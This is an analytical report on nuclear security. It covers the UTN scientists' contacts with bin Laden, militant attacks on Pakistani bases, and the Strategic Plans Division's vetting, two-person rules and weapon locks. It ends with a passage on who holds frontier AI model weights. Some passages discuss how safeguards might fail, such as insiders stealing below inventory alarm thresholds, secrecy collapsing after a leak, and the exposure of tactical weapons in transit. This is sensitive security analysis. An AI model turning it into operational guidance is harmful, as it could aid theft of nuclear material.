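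According to Pakistani officials who spoke to The Washington Post, Mahmood and Majeed admitted meeting Osama bin Laden, his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri and two other al-Qaeda officials in August 2001. They talked for two or three days at a compound in Kabul. Bin Laden said he had, or could get, radioactive material from an Uzbek militant group. The scientists told him nobody could make a nuclear weapon from it. They described the conversation as "academic" and said they had provided no material or specific plans.

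Pakistani authorities detained Mahmood, Majeed and the rest of UTN's board on 23 October 2001 at American request. Mahmood at first denied any nuclear cooperation with bin Laden or the Taliban. After the Taliban abandoned Kabul in November, journalists were among the first to search UTN's houses there. They found drawings that seemed to show an interest in spreading anthrax, along with gas masks and a dismantled rocket. Some other finds were less sinister than they sounded, such as an unclassified American report on the environmental effects of a vaccine factory.

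The scientists changed their statements after interrogators confronted them with the new evidence. On 20 December President George W. Bush froze the American assets of UTN, Mahmood, Majeed and a third director, the industrialist S.M. Tufail. A White House fact sheet issued that day, *Day 100 of the War on Terrorism* (2001), described a meeting at which an associate of bin Laden said he had nuclear material and asked how to make a weapon from it. According to the fact sheet, Mahmood had explained the infrastructure a weapons programme needs and the effects of nuclear weapons. Searchers in Kabul had also found documents on the basic physics of nuclear weapons.

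Majeed had already given his side to a reporter at his garden gate, in the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan Nuclear Expert Recalls Detention*. Mahmood's son spoke to the Associated Press twice in 2002, and his accounts appeared in Fox News' *Pakistani Nuke Scientist Met With Bin Laden, Son Says* and CBS News' *Osama Wanted Nuke Help*. Mahmood gave an interview to a Pakistani newspaper in March 2002 and another, some years later, to Dawn. Their stories differ a good deal:

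| Who gave the account | Meetings with bin Laden | Discussion of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Majeed, November 2001 | He had never met him | None of the charity's work concerned them |
| Pakistani officials, December 2001 | Both scientists met him in August 2001 | Long talks, but no material or specific plans |
| American government, December 2001 | Mahmood met him during 2001 | Mahmood gave information on infrastructure and effects |
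| Mahmood's son, early 2002 | Two, the first by chance at a mosque in Kandahar | None, as far as the son knew |
| Mahmood, March 2002 | He asked for $3 million for development projects | None |
| Mahmood's son, late 2002 | Several, after an al-Qaeda messenger came to his father's hotel in Kabul | Bin Laden asked for help with a bomb, and his father refused |
| Mahmood, to Dawn | The Taliban arranged one at his request | He wanted money for a technical college and passed on no secrets |

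Only Majeed denied any contact, and within a month Pakistani officials were saying that he had admitted it. The second account from Mahmood's son is particularly useful because it contradicts his father on a damaging point. He said bin Laden's conversation invariably returned to nuclear weapons, and that al-Qaeda wanted someone who could train its people and obtain enriched material. If the son is right, Mahmood's claim that they never discussed nuclear weapons is false, although Mahmood may still have refused to help.

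Mahmood's story about the college could also be true. UTN was short of money, bin Laden had a reputation for wealth, and in several versions bin Laden turned down a request for funds. Mahmood might have asked for money and answered questions about bombs at the same meeting. He reportedly failed about six lie detector tests, but such tests are unreliable, and he blamed the results on his age and poor health.

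Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who later ran intelligence at the US Department of Energy, makes the more serious allegation that some time before August 2001 Mahmood offered to build chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes for al-Qaeda and, separately, for Libya. American officials warned Libya's intelligence chief, who later confirmed that his country would have nothing to do with UTN. Mowatt-Larssen was in a good position to know, but he alleges only an offer, and there is no public evidence that Mahmood began building any such programme.

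### What al-Qaeda could have gained

The American government accused Mahmood of giving al-Qaeda knowledge that was, by the government's own description, general. None of these accounts alleges that he or Majeed supplied uranium, plutonium or a weapon. Albright and Higgins also knew of no public information about a transfer of equipment.

Albright and Higgins nonetheless thought the evidence favoured the view that the scientists had passed on nuclear secrets or arranged for others to do so. They judged that the August meeting gave al-Qaeda a "road map" of the steps, equipment and suppliers needed for a weapons programme. A senior Pakistani nuclear official put the chance that the scientists had given the Taliban nuclear arms at "less than zero", because such work takes many people and decades of effort. Other officials argued that men who had never made weapons could not have revealed anything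 important. Albright and Higgins found this second argument especially weak, because illicit weapons programmes have often benefited from people who were not bomb designers.

Mahmood had run a large project that depended on buying restricted equipment abroad, and he knew many people in Pakistan's nuclear establishment. UTN's humanitarian projects could have disguised suspicious imports, and the Taliban government could have certified the imports as civilian. Albright and Higgins feared that al-Qaeda might have had something like a small state programme after several more years, but they thought its effort was still rather primitive in 2001. The scientists had not given al-Qaeda the means to make a bomb by that October, even if it had obtained enough uranium or plutonium.

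Knowledge of this kind might help a terrorist group buy nuclear goods sooner than it would help the group make them. Al-Qaeda seems to have been a poor judge of such goods in the 1990s. According to Mahmood's son, its members once showed his father a box that had cost them a huge amount of money, and he laughed and told them it was nothing. An adviser who can recognise worthless material saves a group from some frauds, and could also recognise genuine material if a thief offered it.

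Writers disagree on what the affair reveals about al-Qaeda's progress. Harmouch (2026) says it helped destroy the idea that the group's interest in such weapons was merely theoretical. Bergen found no evidence that its quest for nuclear weapons had gone beyond talk. Mowatt-Larssen says an al-Qaeda explosives expert carried out nuclear-related experiments in the desert between 1999 and 2001, which would go slightly beyond talk. The expert was reportedly self-taught in nuclear matters, which helps explain why the group wanted Pakistani advice. Together, these accounts describe a group that seriously wanted nuclear weapons but had made very little progress towards them.

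Other scientists may have been involved. USA Today reported in November 2001 that the Taliban and al-Qaeda had approached at least ten Pakistani nuclear scientists in the previous two years. Several had agreed to help, but said they would need their government's permission. American investigators also wanted to question Suleiman Asad and Mohammed Ali Mukhtar, who had reportedly worked at two of Pakistan's most secret nuclear sites. Pakistan said the men were on a research project in Myanmar, where it had sent them shortly after the September attacks, and it did not want to interrupt their work. Pakistani officials also reasonably feared that Washington would use the interviews to learn about Pakistan's own weapons. Outsiders have never been able to fill the gap this left in the investigation.

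### Release without trial

In January 2002 Pakistan decided not to prosecute Mahmood and Majeed, although it had concluded that they broke their oaths of secrecy, an offense that could have brought seven years in prison. According to press reports, the government feared further embarrassment abroad and the disclosure of nuclear secrets in court. It placed the men under close watch and restricted their travel. Mahmood told Dawn that American and Pakistani investigators had privately accepted his innocence, but no public finding supports that claim, and no court has tested his account or the American one.

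The United Nations imposed sanctions on the three directors and their charity, UTN, in December 2001. It removed Majeed and Tufail from the sanctions list in May 2026, noting that both had reportedly died (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries*, 2026). Mahmood was not among the seven people removed. UTN was still on the list in August 2026 (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends Four Entries*, 2026).

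Pakistan noticed the danger while Mahmood still had access to plutonium, and moved him away from it. It did better than the Podolsk institute, where Smirnov kept his access until his arrest. But Mahmood still had his knowledge after losing his job. He was also resentful, had powerful friends and now had a great deal of free time, and for more than a year nobody stopped him from travelling to Afghanistan. A system that only controls access to nuclear sites will miss an insider of this kind.

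### The Khan network

A.Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, supplied sensitive nuclear technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran for years before his network was exposed in 2003. He confessed on Pakistani state television in February 2004 but retracted the confession years later, and Japan Today's *Controversial father of Pakistan nuclear bomb dies at age 85* reports that he denied any secret sales. In The New York Times' *Two Worrisome Cases*, Mowatt-Larssen writes that the United States acted to break up both Khan's network and UTN after Pakistan's security services had failed to catch them. Joshi notes in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* that outsiders still do not know who else in the political and military establishment took part. The case is good evidence that a senior insider could escape control or operate with powerful people's consent, but much weaker evidence of a route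 to terrorists, because Khan's known customers were states.

### Attacks on military bases

Armed attack is a different danger, since gunmen might seize material without any scientist's help. Joshi describes the alarm in August 2009 after the academic Shaun Gregory pointed out that militants had attacked several military sites suspected of links to nuclear weapons. Joshi's own examples from 2007 and 2008 include attacks at Sargodha, Wah and Kamra. The label "attack on a nuclear base" can mislead, since at Kamra in December 2007 a bomber targeted a school bus carrying employees' children on a public road outside the air base.

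On 10 October 2009 about ten gunmen in army uniforms attacked the army's general headquarters in Rawalpindi. They took dozens of hostages and held out for roughly 22 hours, until commandos stormed the building. More than a dozen soldiers and hostages died. Troops killed nine attackers and captured the leader, a former soldier in the army medical corps known as Dr Usman. His earlier service gave the group some inside knowledge. A military court later sentenced him to death. The headquarters was a command centre, and there is no good evidence that it stored nuclear weapons.

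Militants attacked the Mehran naval base in Karachi on 22 and 23 May 2011 and held out for about 16 hours. Estimates of their number range from about four to more than a dozen. They destroyed two American-built maritime patrol aircraft and killed at least ten members of the security forces. The Pakistani Taliban, a militant alliance fighting the Pakistani state, claimed responsibility. The journalist Syed Saleem Shahzad then reported that al-Qaeda had sympathisers inside the navy, and that the attack followed failed talks over the navy's arrest of some of them. He disappeared two days after the article was published and was soon found dead. His report relied on unnamed sources, so inside help at Mehran is plausible but less firmly established than at Rawalpindi. Press speculation about nuclear weapons concerned a different base, Masroor, about 25 km away.

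The Kamra air base, north-west of Islamabad, had the strongest alleged nuclear link. Nine militants attacked it in August 2012 and fought for a few hours. Salik and Luongo write in *Challenges for Pakistan’s Nuclear Security* that the attackers got through the perimeter fence but not much further before the security forces killed them all. Their rocket-propelled grenades damaged parked airborne warning radar aircraft. One or two members of the security forces also died. Many news reports suggested that part of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal was at the base. A Pakistani spokesman denied it, and American military and diplomatic officials ruled out any threat to nuclear weapons. Some people suspected inside help, but the attackers did not obviously need it, because the fence was barbed wire and the aircraft were visible from a distance.

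Militants have continued to attack bases since then. The clearest of these cases of inside help came in September 2014, when a group that included serving or former naval personnel tried to seize the frigate Zulfiqar at the Karachi dockyard. A naval court later sentenced five officers to death. In November 2023 nine gunmen got into an air force training base at Mianwali and, by the military's account, damaged three aircraft that were no longer in use. The United Nations (2025) reported that the Pakistani Taliban had carried out many high-profile attacks in Pakistan from Afghan soil.

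### Thieves or saboteurs

If former soldiers and sympathetic officers can help gunmen get into army headquarters or onto a warship, they might do the same at a nuclear site. In *Two Worrisome Cases*, Mowatt-Larssen applied the weak-link idea to sites within a single country. Pakistan disperses its nuclear assets, and he warned that extremists working with insiders could exploit a lapse at any one site. Dispersal protects the arsenal against an Indian strike, but it also means more sites to guard and more people to vet.

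Salik and Luongo argue instead that suicide attackers want to cause as much damage as possible and have no interest in carrying anything away. Air bases cover large areas behind fences that a determined group can breach, and parked aircraft are easy to hit. They cite the Afghan Taliban's attack on Camp Bastion, a remote British base in Afghanistan with sophisticated sensors, where the attackers destroyed five aircraft. Salik was defending his former employer, having been an official of the Strategic Plans Division, which runs and guards Pakistan's nuclear programme. But the damage at Mehran and Kamra fits their explanation well.

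A thief also has to know which building holds the material, get through its inner defences, and leave with it while the army is looking for him, and these attackers never attempted any of that. Apart from the men who reportedly escaped from Mehran, none of the attackers at the three main targets got away. But gunmen survived inside army headquarters for most of a day, which might be long enough to break into a poorly built store. The attacks are strong evidence that militants can cross an outer perimeter and that some had inside help. They provide very little evidence about the inner defences of nuclear sites, because none of these attackers is known to have reached them.

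Joshi noted that militants might strike a nuclear facility without having chosen it because it was nuclear. Some militants also had nuclear weapons in mind. In July 2009 Zawahiri told Pakistanis that the United States wanted to take control of their arsenal, and militants were discussing on internet forums how they might take it over themselves. In 2012 the Pakistani Taliban reportedly threatened the nuclear complex at Dera Ghazi Khan, in southern Punjab, but no attack followed.

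### No confirmed theft

There is no publicly confirmed theft of a Pakistani nuclear weapon, or of Pakistani HEU or separated plutonium. None of the incidents on the IAEA's confirmed list, which ends in 2007, is known to involve Pakistani material. For later years, the only evidence is the lack of any credible public report of such a theft. Bergen writes that none of the known HEU thieves between 1993 and 2006 had links to al-Qaeda.

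That absence deserves some weight, but less than it would in a more open country, because Pakistan's government might conceal a theft. A Pakistani official told The New York Times that in the mid-1990s, when Pakistan had already assembled some nuclear weapons, he had instructions to tell Americans it was not developing any.

Most of the known Soviet thieves were caught because they needed money and went looking for a buyer. An insider who shared Mahmood's beliefs could give material directly to a group he already knew, without the risk of showing a sample to an undercover police officer.

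## How analysts and officials rate Pakistan's nuclear security

An insider who wanted to give nuclear material to militants would first have to get it past the Pakistani military's Strategic Plans Division (SPD). Few of the analysts who argue about the SPD's system have seen it from the inside, and most of what outsiders know about its methods comes from its serving and retired officers. American auditors could visit some Russian sites and count the buildings with new alarms, but nobody has published a comparable inspection of Pakistan's military sites.

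### The Strategic Plans Division

Before 1999 no single office was ultimately responsible for supervising Pakistan's nuclear programme. In February 2000 the government approved the National Command Authority, a group of political and military leaders that makes policy on developing and using nuclear weapons. The prime minister chairs it, and the SPD is its secretariat.

*Thinking about Pakistan's Nuclear Security in Peacetime, Crisis and War* (Clary, 2010) describes how the SPD works, drawing on public sources and conversations with Pakistani officers. General Khalid Kidwai headed the SPD until December 2013, and much of what is public about it comes from his briefings and from his former deputies Feroz Hassan Khan and Naeem Salik. Articles that agree on a detail may therefore all be relying on the same few officers.

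The SPD guards its sites in layers. Fences, sensors and cameras protect an inner perimeter, counter-intelligence teams look for threats outside it, and the ISI forms the outermost layer. Each nuclear organisation used to control its own inner perimeter, so A.Q. Khan oversaw the security staff at his own laboratory. The SPD took control of the inner perimeters after Khan's network was exposed.

The guard force has grown quickly. Clary put it at 9,000 to 10,000 people in 2010. Three years later, Salik and Luongo put it at 20,000 and expected it to reach 28,000 within a few years. *Assessing Nuclear Security Risks in Pakistan* (Noor, 2023) still gave 20,000, so either the expansion stopped or the published number is old. The first guards were mostly retired soldiers, but the SPD has been replacing them with recruits from its own academy, who receive training similar to that of special forces.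 The guards would make a raid difficult, but they offer less protection against theft by employees with authorized access.

### Separate parts, two people and a code

President Pervez Musharraf said in 2003 that Pakistan kept its warheads and missiles in different places. The American defence department had judged in 2001 that Pakistan probably stored the warheads themselves as components. If the nuclear cores and triggers are in different buildings, a thief would need to break into both to get a complete bomb. Clary inferred that Pakistan had between a few and about a dozen storage sites, far fewer places to guard than if each missile had its warhead attached.

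According to a former SPD officer, two people are required to move a weapon and three to arm it. Pakistan also has some form of permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or detonating a weapon without authorization. A senior Pakistani scientist said on television in 2004 that every warhead had a code lock. Two SPD officials later claimed only that no one person could operate a weapon, which Clary considered a much lower standard.

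The analyst Ashley Tellis, whom Clary cites, distinguished a padlock on a container from a code built into the weapon's design. He thought Pakistan could make the padlocks but was less sure about the built-in codes. The difference matters because a padlock no longer protects a weapon once its crew has taken it out of the container.

None of these measures protects uranium that is not yet in a weapon. According to Hoodbhoy and Mian (2016), in *Securing Pakistan’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Pakistan had about 3 tonnes of 90%-enriched HEU and 200 kg of plutonium at the end of 2014. The HEU contained about 2,700 kg of U-235, or 108 significant quantities. The two physicists, long-time critics of the programme, worry more about the HEU because a small group could build a bomb from it more easily than from plutonium.

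The SPD tries to catch thefts of material through regular and surprise inspections that compare production with waste. These should in principle expose the method Smirnov used at Podolsk, where he hid his thefts within the losses the books allowed for. But Feroz Khan (2009), in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan: Separating Myth From Reality*, concedes that a criminal could work out an alarm's threshold and steal less than that each time. Pakistan's assurances are therefore more convincing about protecting finished warheads than about preventing the gradual theft of material.

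### Vetting for belief

Kidwai estimated that about 70,000 people worked in the nuclear complex, including 7,000 to 8,000 scientists and about 2,000 people with what he called critical knowledge. The SPD screens them with the help of three intelligence agencies, through nearly identical reliability programmes for military and civilian staff. Investigators examine a person's finances, psychological state, friends, family and political views. They repeat the check every two years and sometimes at random. The intelligence agencies also monitor scientists after they retire.

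Clary reports that only about 5% of lower-ranking military candidates passed the screening in 2002. The most senior people were exempt until the A.Q. Khan affair made the danger obvious. Feroz Khan describes more frequent reviews, some quarterly, but these may apply only to certain posts.

The hardest part of screening staff is judging their religious beliefs. Feroz Khan told a reporter that the system could distinguish a fundamentalist from someone who was "simply pious". A senior SPD officer described an employee who had broken no law but lost his job after he handed out pamphlets for an ultraconservative Islamic party and urged colleagues to join him at a mosque for its rallies.

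Hoodbhoy and Mian doubt that anyone can make this distinction reliably. They say applicants have had to state their sect, their spiritual leader, the mosque where they pray on Fridays and how many times a day they pray. A devout, law-abiding conservative and a potential traitor could give the same answers. The dismissed employee was easy to identify because he advertised his views at work. Hoodbhoy and Mian also ask who checks the officers making the decisions, and note that Kidwai himself said the SPD was "not an island" within the armed forces.

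Mowatt-Larssen (2009) adds in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan: Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Terrorism* that screeners may miss an employee who is loyal to Pakistan but hates the United States, because that hostility might not alarm officers whose job is to protect the Pakistani state. Mahmood fits this description fairly well, since he had served the nuclear programme for decades before he met bin Laden.

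Clary answers that vetting is only one of several safeguards. Invented figures illustrate his point. If one in every thousand of the 70,000 employees would help militants, there would be 70 such people, and screening that caught 90% of them would leave seven. If it also wrongly rejected 5% of everyone else, about 3,500 loyal people would lose their jobs. But if the SPD paired the remaining staff at random, a disloyal employee would get a disloyal partner only about once in 11,000 pairings.

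This calculation treats disloyal people as scattered at random, but they may not be. They can recruit each other, as the naval officers who tried to seize the frigate Zulfiqar evidently did. A two-person rule protects much less well against disloyal friends who arrange to work the same shift.

### Insiders working with outsiders

Mowatt-Larssen thought the greatest danger was collaboration between insiders and outsiders, and that this danger was greater in Pakistan than anywhere else. As a former intelligence official he had probably seen secret reports, but his published argument does not depend on them. He argued that extremism was rising in the society from which the nuclear establishment recruits, and that insiders had already helped terrorists elsewhere, so statistically some employees were likely to be willing to cooperate.

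He thought terrorists were less likely to steal a warhead than to gradually acquire enough leaked technology, design knowledge and material to build a bomb. Although much of the article is alarming in tone, he judged a major breakdown in security very unlikely at the time.

Hoodbhoy and Mian concentrate on the army. They argue that General Zia-ul-Haq, who took power in 1977, gave it a religious mission, and that it later worked closely with Islamist fighters in Afghanistan and Kashmir. After 2001 its soldiers had to fight men they had regarded as comrades. They describe the result as two armies, one that defends the country's borders and its own privileges, and a leaderless one that wants a state run by Islamic law. In 1995 the authorities arrested a major general and 38 other officers over a planned coup, and in 2012 a court martial convicted a brigadier of links to a radical group.

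These cases are good evidence that extremists have reached senior ranks. They are less useful for estimating how many extremists serve in the nuclear forces, whose members go through extra screening. Clary makes the same point about the air force and army personnel who tried to kill Musharraf in 2003. He found no report that any of them had been through more than the normal checks for military service.

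Shapoo (2025), in *Fragile safeguards*, plots the vulnerability of nuclear assets against the capability of the adversary in a two-by-two matrix. Citing two attacks on Pakistan's defence establishment, he argues that inside help greatly increases the risk of a breach, and that the risk persists despite better physical security.

A matrix of this kind would usefully put Pakistan's sites and the Russian institutes of the early 1990s in different boxes. But an insider changes both measures, because someone who knows the guards' routine makes the site easier to enter and the attackers more capable. Boxes marked "high" and "low" also cannot show how likely an attempt is.

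### If Pakistan's government lost control

Clary worked through several ways in which political upheaval could threaten the weapons:

| Scenario | Clary's view of its likelihood | Why the weapons might stay secure |
|---|---|---|
| Islamists take over the state | Small | They had never won more than 11% of the vote |
| Islamist officers overthrow the army's leaders | Improbable | No coup by lower-level officers had succeeded, and army chiefs scrutinise promotions |
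| Officers start a local mutiny | More plausible | Rebels might not know of a nearby site, and would have to defeat its guards |
| The state suddenly loses a province outside Punjab | More plausible | Pakistan may keep sensitive material in or near Punjab, or could move it in time |
| The whole state collapses | Very unlikely | State failure is rare, and Pakistan's institutions were stronger than outsiders assumed |

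The table is more useful than a single judgment of whether the arsenal is "safe", because each row gives a reason that a reader can dispute. Mowatt-Larssen, for example, asked whether the military could prevent a catastrophe if a colonel with hundreds of troops decided to seize a weapons site. Clary would reply that the colonel probably wouldn't know where the site was. That argument works for an infantry colonel but not for one in the nuclear forces.

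Clary concluded that analysts had exaggerated the danger but that it was still unacceptably high. He thought nobody could know whether Pakistan's precautions were enough for the threats it faced.

### Secrecy and the fear of American seizure

Pakistan depends heavily on hiding its weapons. Clary calls secrecy its most important protection against outsiders, since militants can't attack a site they can't find. High walls and large convoys would make a site or a shipment harder to rob, but would also reveal it. The SPD therefore keeps the locations secret even from ordinary military officers nearby, and moves weapons without a conspicuous escort.

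Mowatt-Larssen accepts that relying on secrecy makes sense in Pakistan's circumstances, but warns that it could backfire. If an insider reveals a storage site or a route, attackers will meet fewer physical barriers than they would in Russia or the United States. Protection that depends on secrecy can also fail all at once, whereas thieves still have to get through physical barriers after they learn the location.

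Pakistan is hiding its weapons from other states as well as from militants. It has feared an Indian strike for decades, and many Pakistanis believe the United States plans to seize the arsenal in a crisis. After American special forces raided bin Laden's house in Abbottabad in May 2011, Pakistani politicians and journalists asked whether the military could protect its nuclear sites from a similar raid.

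Before that raid, Feroz Khan argued that Western alarm was dangerous because it could push Washington into a disastrous intervention and encouraged Pakistan to prepare against Americans rather than deal with threats at home. Noor says that reports of American plans have led to greater secrecy and dispersal. If she is right, the United States may have made the weapons harder to guard by publicly expressing concern about them. Mowatt-Larssen shared some of this concern and proposed that Washington give Pakistan high-level assurances that it would not intervene.

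### Short-range weapons in a crisis

Most of Pakistan's reassurances apply to peacetime. In a war with India, the military would have to take weapons out of storage, attach them to missiles and send them out on the roads. Clary accepted that this would modestly increase the risk from accidents and failed communications, but thought the fear of theft was overblown because each launcher would have a large security team and a group would need a lot of luck to intercept one.

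He assumed that launchers would move away from the fighting, but short-range weapons have to stay near it. Pakistan developed the Nasr, a mobile missile with a low-yield warhead, to stop Indian troops once they cross the border. Hoodbhoy and Mian add that the older warheads were heavy and easy to keep apart from their missiles, while the compact warheads for newer systems may have to be built into them. Pakistan would then lose one of its main safeguards, the separate storage of warheads and missiles.

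Shapoo (2017), in *Terrorist Threats to Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, describes how insiders could exploit the movement of these weapons to the front. Some weapons would have to be ready to fire, and their use might depend on a mid-level commander who knows little about the wider battle. A few disloyal officers could be assigned to transport them. These officers would already have the weapon, so they would not need the luck that Clary thought a thief would require. Shapoo is a former senior Indian police officer and judges Pakistan's army harshly, but this part of his argument follows from how the weapons are meant to be used.

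Clary quoted a 2003 article in which Feroz Khan argued that Pakistan would have to let local commanders launch nuclear weapons without orders from the National Command Authority in an extreme emergency. If those commanders' crews can fire a weapon without a code from headquarters, a thief who takes it from them may be able to do so too. Clary warned that Pakistani practice had probably changed since the article, and found too little public information to settle the matter.

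A terrorist group that stole a warhead would also not have to build a bomb, the step at which Bunn's example assumed 60% of groups would fail. President Barack Obama said in 2016 that small nuclear weapons were at greater risk of theft. Kidwai replied to such criticism that Pakistan would keep its short-range weapons.

### American help and its limits

After its 1998 tests, Pakistan asked the United States for permissive action links, which are locks for nuclear weapons. The United States refused because safer weapons would have allowed Pakistan to keep them on higher alert. In 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell offered help with security. Feroz Khan says the SPD accepted training but declined technology it considered intrusive. American law also restricted the export of the locks, and fitting them would have required Pakistan to share details of its weapon designs.

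The New York Times reported that American help came to about $100 million and included fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for tracking nuclear material. This is hard to reconcile with Feroz Khan's statement that Pakistan accepted only training. The more detailed American account is probably closer to the truth, because public suspicion of the United States gave Pakistani officers reason to play down foreign equipment. Both sides agree that Pakistan received no permissive action links.

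The US energy department had insisted on visiting buildings in Russia to check its upgrades, whereas Pakistan accepted equipment only if the Americans did not learn where it went. Mowatt-Larssen still thought the money was well spent, partly because the contacts would be valuable in an emergency. But the arrangement gave outsiders little evidence about results, since American officials could know that Pakistan had received a radiation monitor without knowing whether it was in use.

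### Public reassurance and private doubt

American leaders often sounded confident about Pakistan's nuclear security. Admiral Michael Mullen, then the most senior American military officer, said in May 2009 that he was "comfortable" that the weapons were secure. General David Petraeus called the security of the sites adequate, and President Obama expressed confidence that militants would not get hold of the arsenal. These leaders had access to intelligence that outside analysts lacked, but they did not explain their reasoning.

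U.S. officials also had diplomatic reasons to praise Pakistan's nuclear security. Clary advised the Obama administration to keep praising Pakistan's work in public, because anonymous remarks about American fears were discouraging cooperation. The advice is reasonable, but it makes the praise less useful as evidence of how secure the weapons are.

Secret documents that Edward Snowden gave to The Washington Post suggest that American officials knew less than they implied when they confidently called Pakistan's arsenal safe. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had warned that the security of Pakistan's weapons and material was among the most critical gaps in American intelligence, though such a gap does not show that security was poor.

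Pakistani leaders made larger claims. In 2008 Musharraf compared the SPD to an army unit and challenged anyone to take even a bullet from such a unit. Hoodbhoy and Mian point out that two weeks later the Taliban reportedly captured four military trucks, some carrying ammunition. The trucks did not belong to the SPD, so the episode mainly casts doubt on Musharraf's comparison. Salik and Luongo, who are generally favourable, admit that the military is not very transparent about nuclear security and that civilian oversight is modest.

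Successive heads of the IAEA have also praised Pakistan, but for its civilian programme. Noor recommends that Pakistan invite an IAEA peer-review mission, in which foreign experts assess a country's physical protection at its request. Because the host decides what the experts see, Pakistan could accept a mission without exposing its weapons, but the visit would reveal little about the military sites that worry people most.

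### The index and the comparison with India

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, publishes an index comparing countries' nuclear security. Its 2023 edition ranked Pakistan 19th of 22 countries for the security of weapons-usable materials, just ahead of India, Iran and North Korea, and 32nd of 47 for protecting nuclear facilities from sabotage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) says conditions have deteriorated for the first time across the countries with the greatest responsibility for nuclear materials and facilities, and that progress against insider threats has stalled.

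An index like this is good at recording laws, treaty commitments and published regulations, but it cannot measure whether guards are loyal or cameras work. Some of its scoring criteria also suit Pakistan badly. A country's score falls if it gives fewer international assurances or becomes less transparent, although Pakistan treats secrecy as protection. Larger plutonium stocks also lower the score, but in Bunn's model stock size adds little to the risk of theft.

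Pakistan's defenders complain that other countries get less scrutiny. Feroz Khan recalls that classified papers from the Los Alamos laboratory turned up in a trailer park in 2006, and that an American bomber carried nuclear warheads across the country by mistake in 2007. Clary notes at least 13 cases in India in which radioactive sources were stolen and were not recovered. These sources could not produce a nuclear explosion, but the thefts suggest that India's controls have flaws.

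Such comparisons rebut the charge that Pakistan is unusually careless, but they don't resolve concerns about its surroundings. Clary thought Pakistan's security measures might be as effective as any other nuclear power's, but that its weapons faced greater threats than almost any other country's.

### War and a new command structure

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that Pakistan has about 170 warheads, the same as in 2023. Aspenia Online's *India and Pakistan, nuclear rivals* reports that in January 2025 the Pakistani Taliban abducted 17 atomic energy commission employees who worked at a uranium mine and demanded the release of prisoners. Uranium from a mine is far from weapons-usable, but the kidnapping shows that militants can coerce nuclear workers as well as recruit them, and even perfect vetting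 for loyalty would not prevent coercion.

India and Pakistan fought a brief conflict in May 2025, and rumours spread that an Indian strike had caused a radiation leak at a Pakistani nuclear site. The IAEA said that, based on the information it had, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation. Its statement is useful evidence against the rumour, but has no bearing on whether Pakistan moved any weapons or how well it guarded them.

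Later that year Pakistan amended its constitution and reorganised its military command, as Sara Harmouch describes in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal is Becoming More Vulnerable*. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff. The army chief also became Chief of Defence Forces, and a new Commander of the National Strategic Command took on nuclear responsibilities. Critics fear that in a crisis it could be unclear who coordinates the services and who controls nuclear weapons. But concentrating authority in the army could also make orders clearer. Harmouch does not claim that the amendment changed the guard force or the vetting.

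She is more worried about the war between Pakistan and Afghanistan. The United States suspended most security assistance to Pakistan in 2018 and has been less able to monitor militant networks since leaving Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda again has a refuge in Afghanistan and is working more closely with the Pakistani Taliban. In April 2026 it appealed to Pakistan's soldiers to overthrow their leaders and told pilots to attack their commanders.

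Harmouch thinks a compromised officer or a sympathetic technician is a more plausible threat than al-Qaeda stealing a warhead, which she does not expect soon. Mowatt-Larssen took a similar view in 2009. She offers fairly strong evidence that outside pressure on al-Qaeda has weakened, but little direct evidence that the SPD's own safeguards have. Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA, has said that American intelligence may be the reason al-Qaeda never got a Pakistani weapon. If he is right, Pakistan's clean record is partly due to American help that it no longer has.

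## Who holds frontier model weights and how well they guard them

Nobody publishes a list of who has copies of frontier model weights, whereas independent experts publish estimates of each country's plutonium. Researchers trying to identify the holders have to rely on company announcements, contracts and a few press releases. Many of these describe a model as "available" or "deployed", which could mean that a customer received the weights or only that it can send questions to a model on someone else's computers.

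### The holders in late 2026

The leading closed models come mainly from American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Other organizations hold copies of some of these models or are allowed to use them.

| Who | What they have | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed models | Readable weights | How many copies exist, and how many employees can reach them |
| Cloud companies that serve other firms' models | Copies that run on their machines | Whether their own staff can read the copies |
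| Los Alamos National Laboratory | A copy of OpenAI's o3 | Whether the copy is encrypted, and who has the keys |
| American defence department | Use of OpenAI models in a classified cloud | Who could copy a model from that cloud |
| American agencies using ChatGPT Enterprise | Access only | |
| Data centres in the Gulf monarchies | Advanced chips, some of which serve American models | Whether anyone there can read the weights |
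| Developers of open-weight models | Readable weights, which they later publish | How they guard a model before its release |

Developers need their weights in readable form because training works by changing them, but they rarely own all the computers they use. OpenAI has relied on data centres belonging to Microsoft, Oracle and others, and Anthropic on those of Amazon and Google. Even a developer that never gives customers a copy of its weights therefore depends partly on the security of its data-centre providers.

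Cloud companies also sell other firms' models to their own customers. According to the documentation for Amazon's service, Bedrock, Amazon copies each developer's model into accounts that it operates and the developer cannot enter. This is meant to keep customers' questions hidden from the developer, but it also makes Amazon a legitimate holder. Microsoft has been one since at least 2023, through its partnership with OpenAI.

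The best-documented government copy of frontier model weights is at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there. An OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to a Vox passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network, for researchers at all three American nuclear weapons laboratories.

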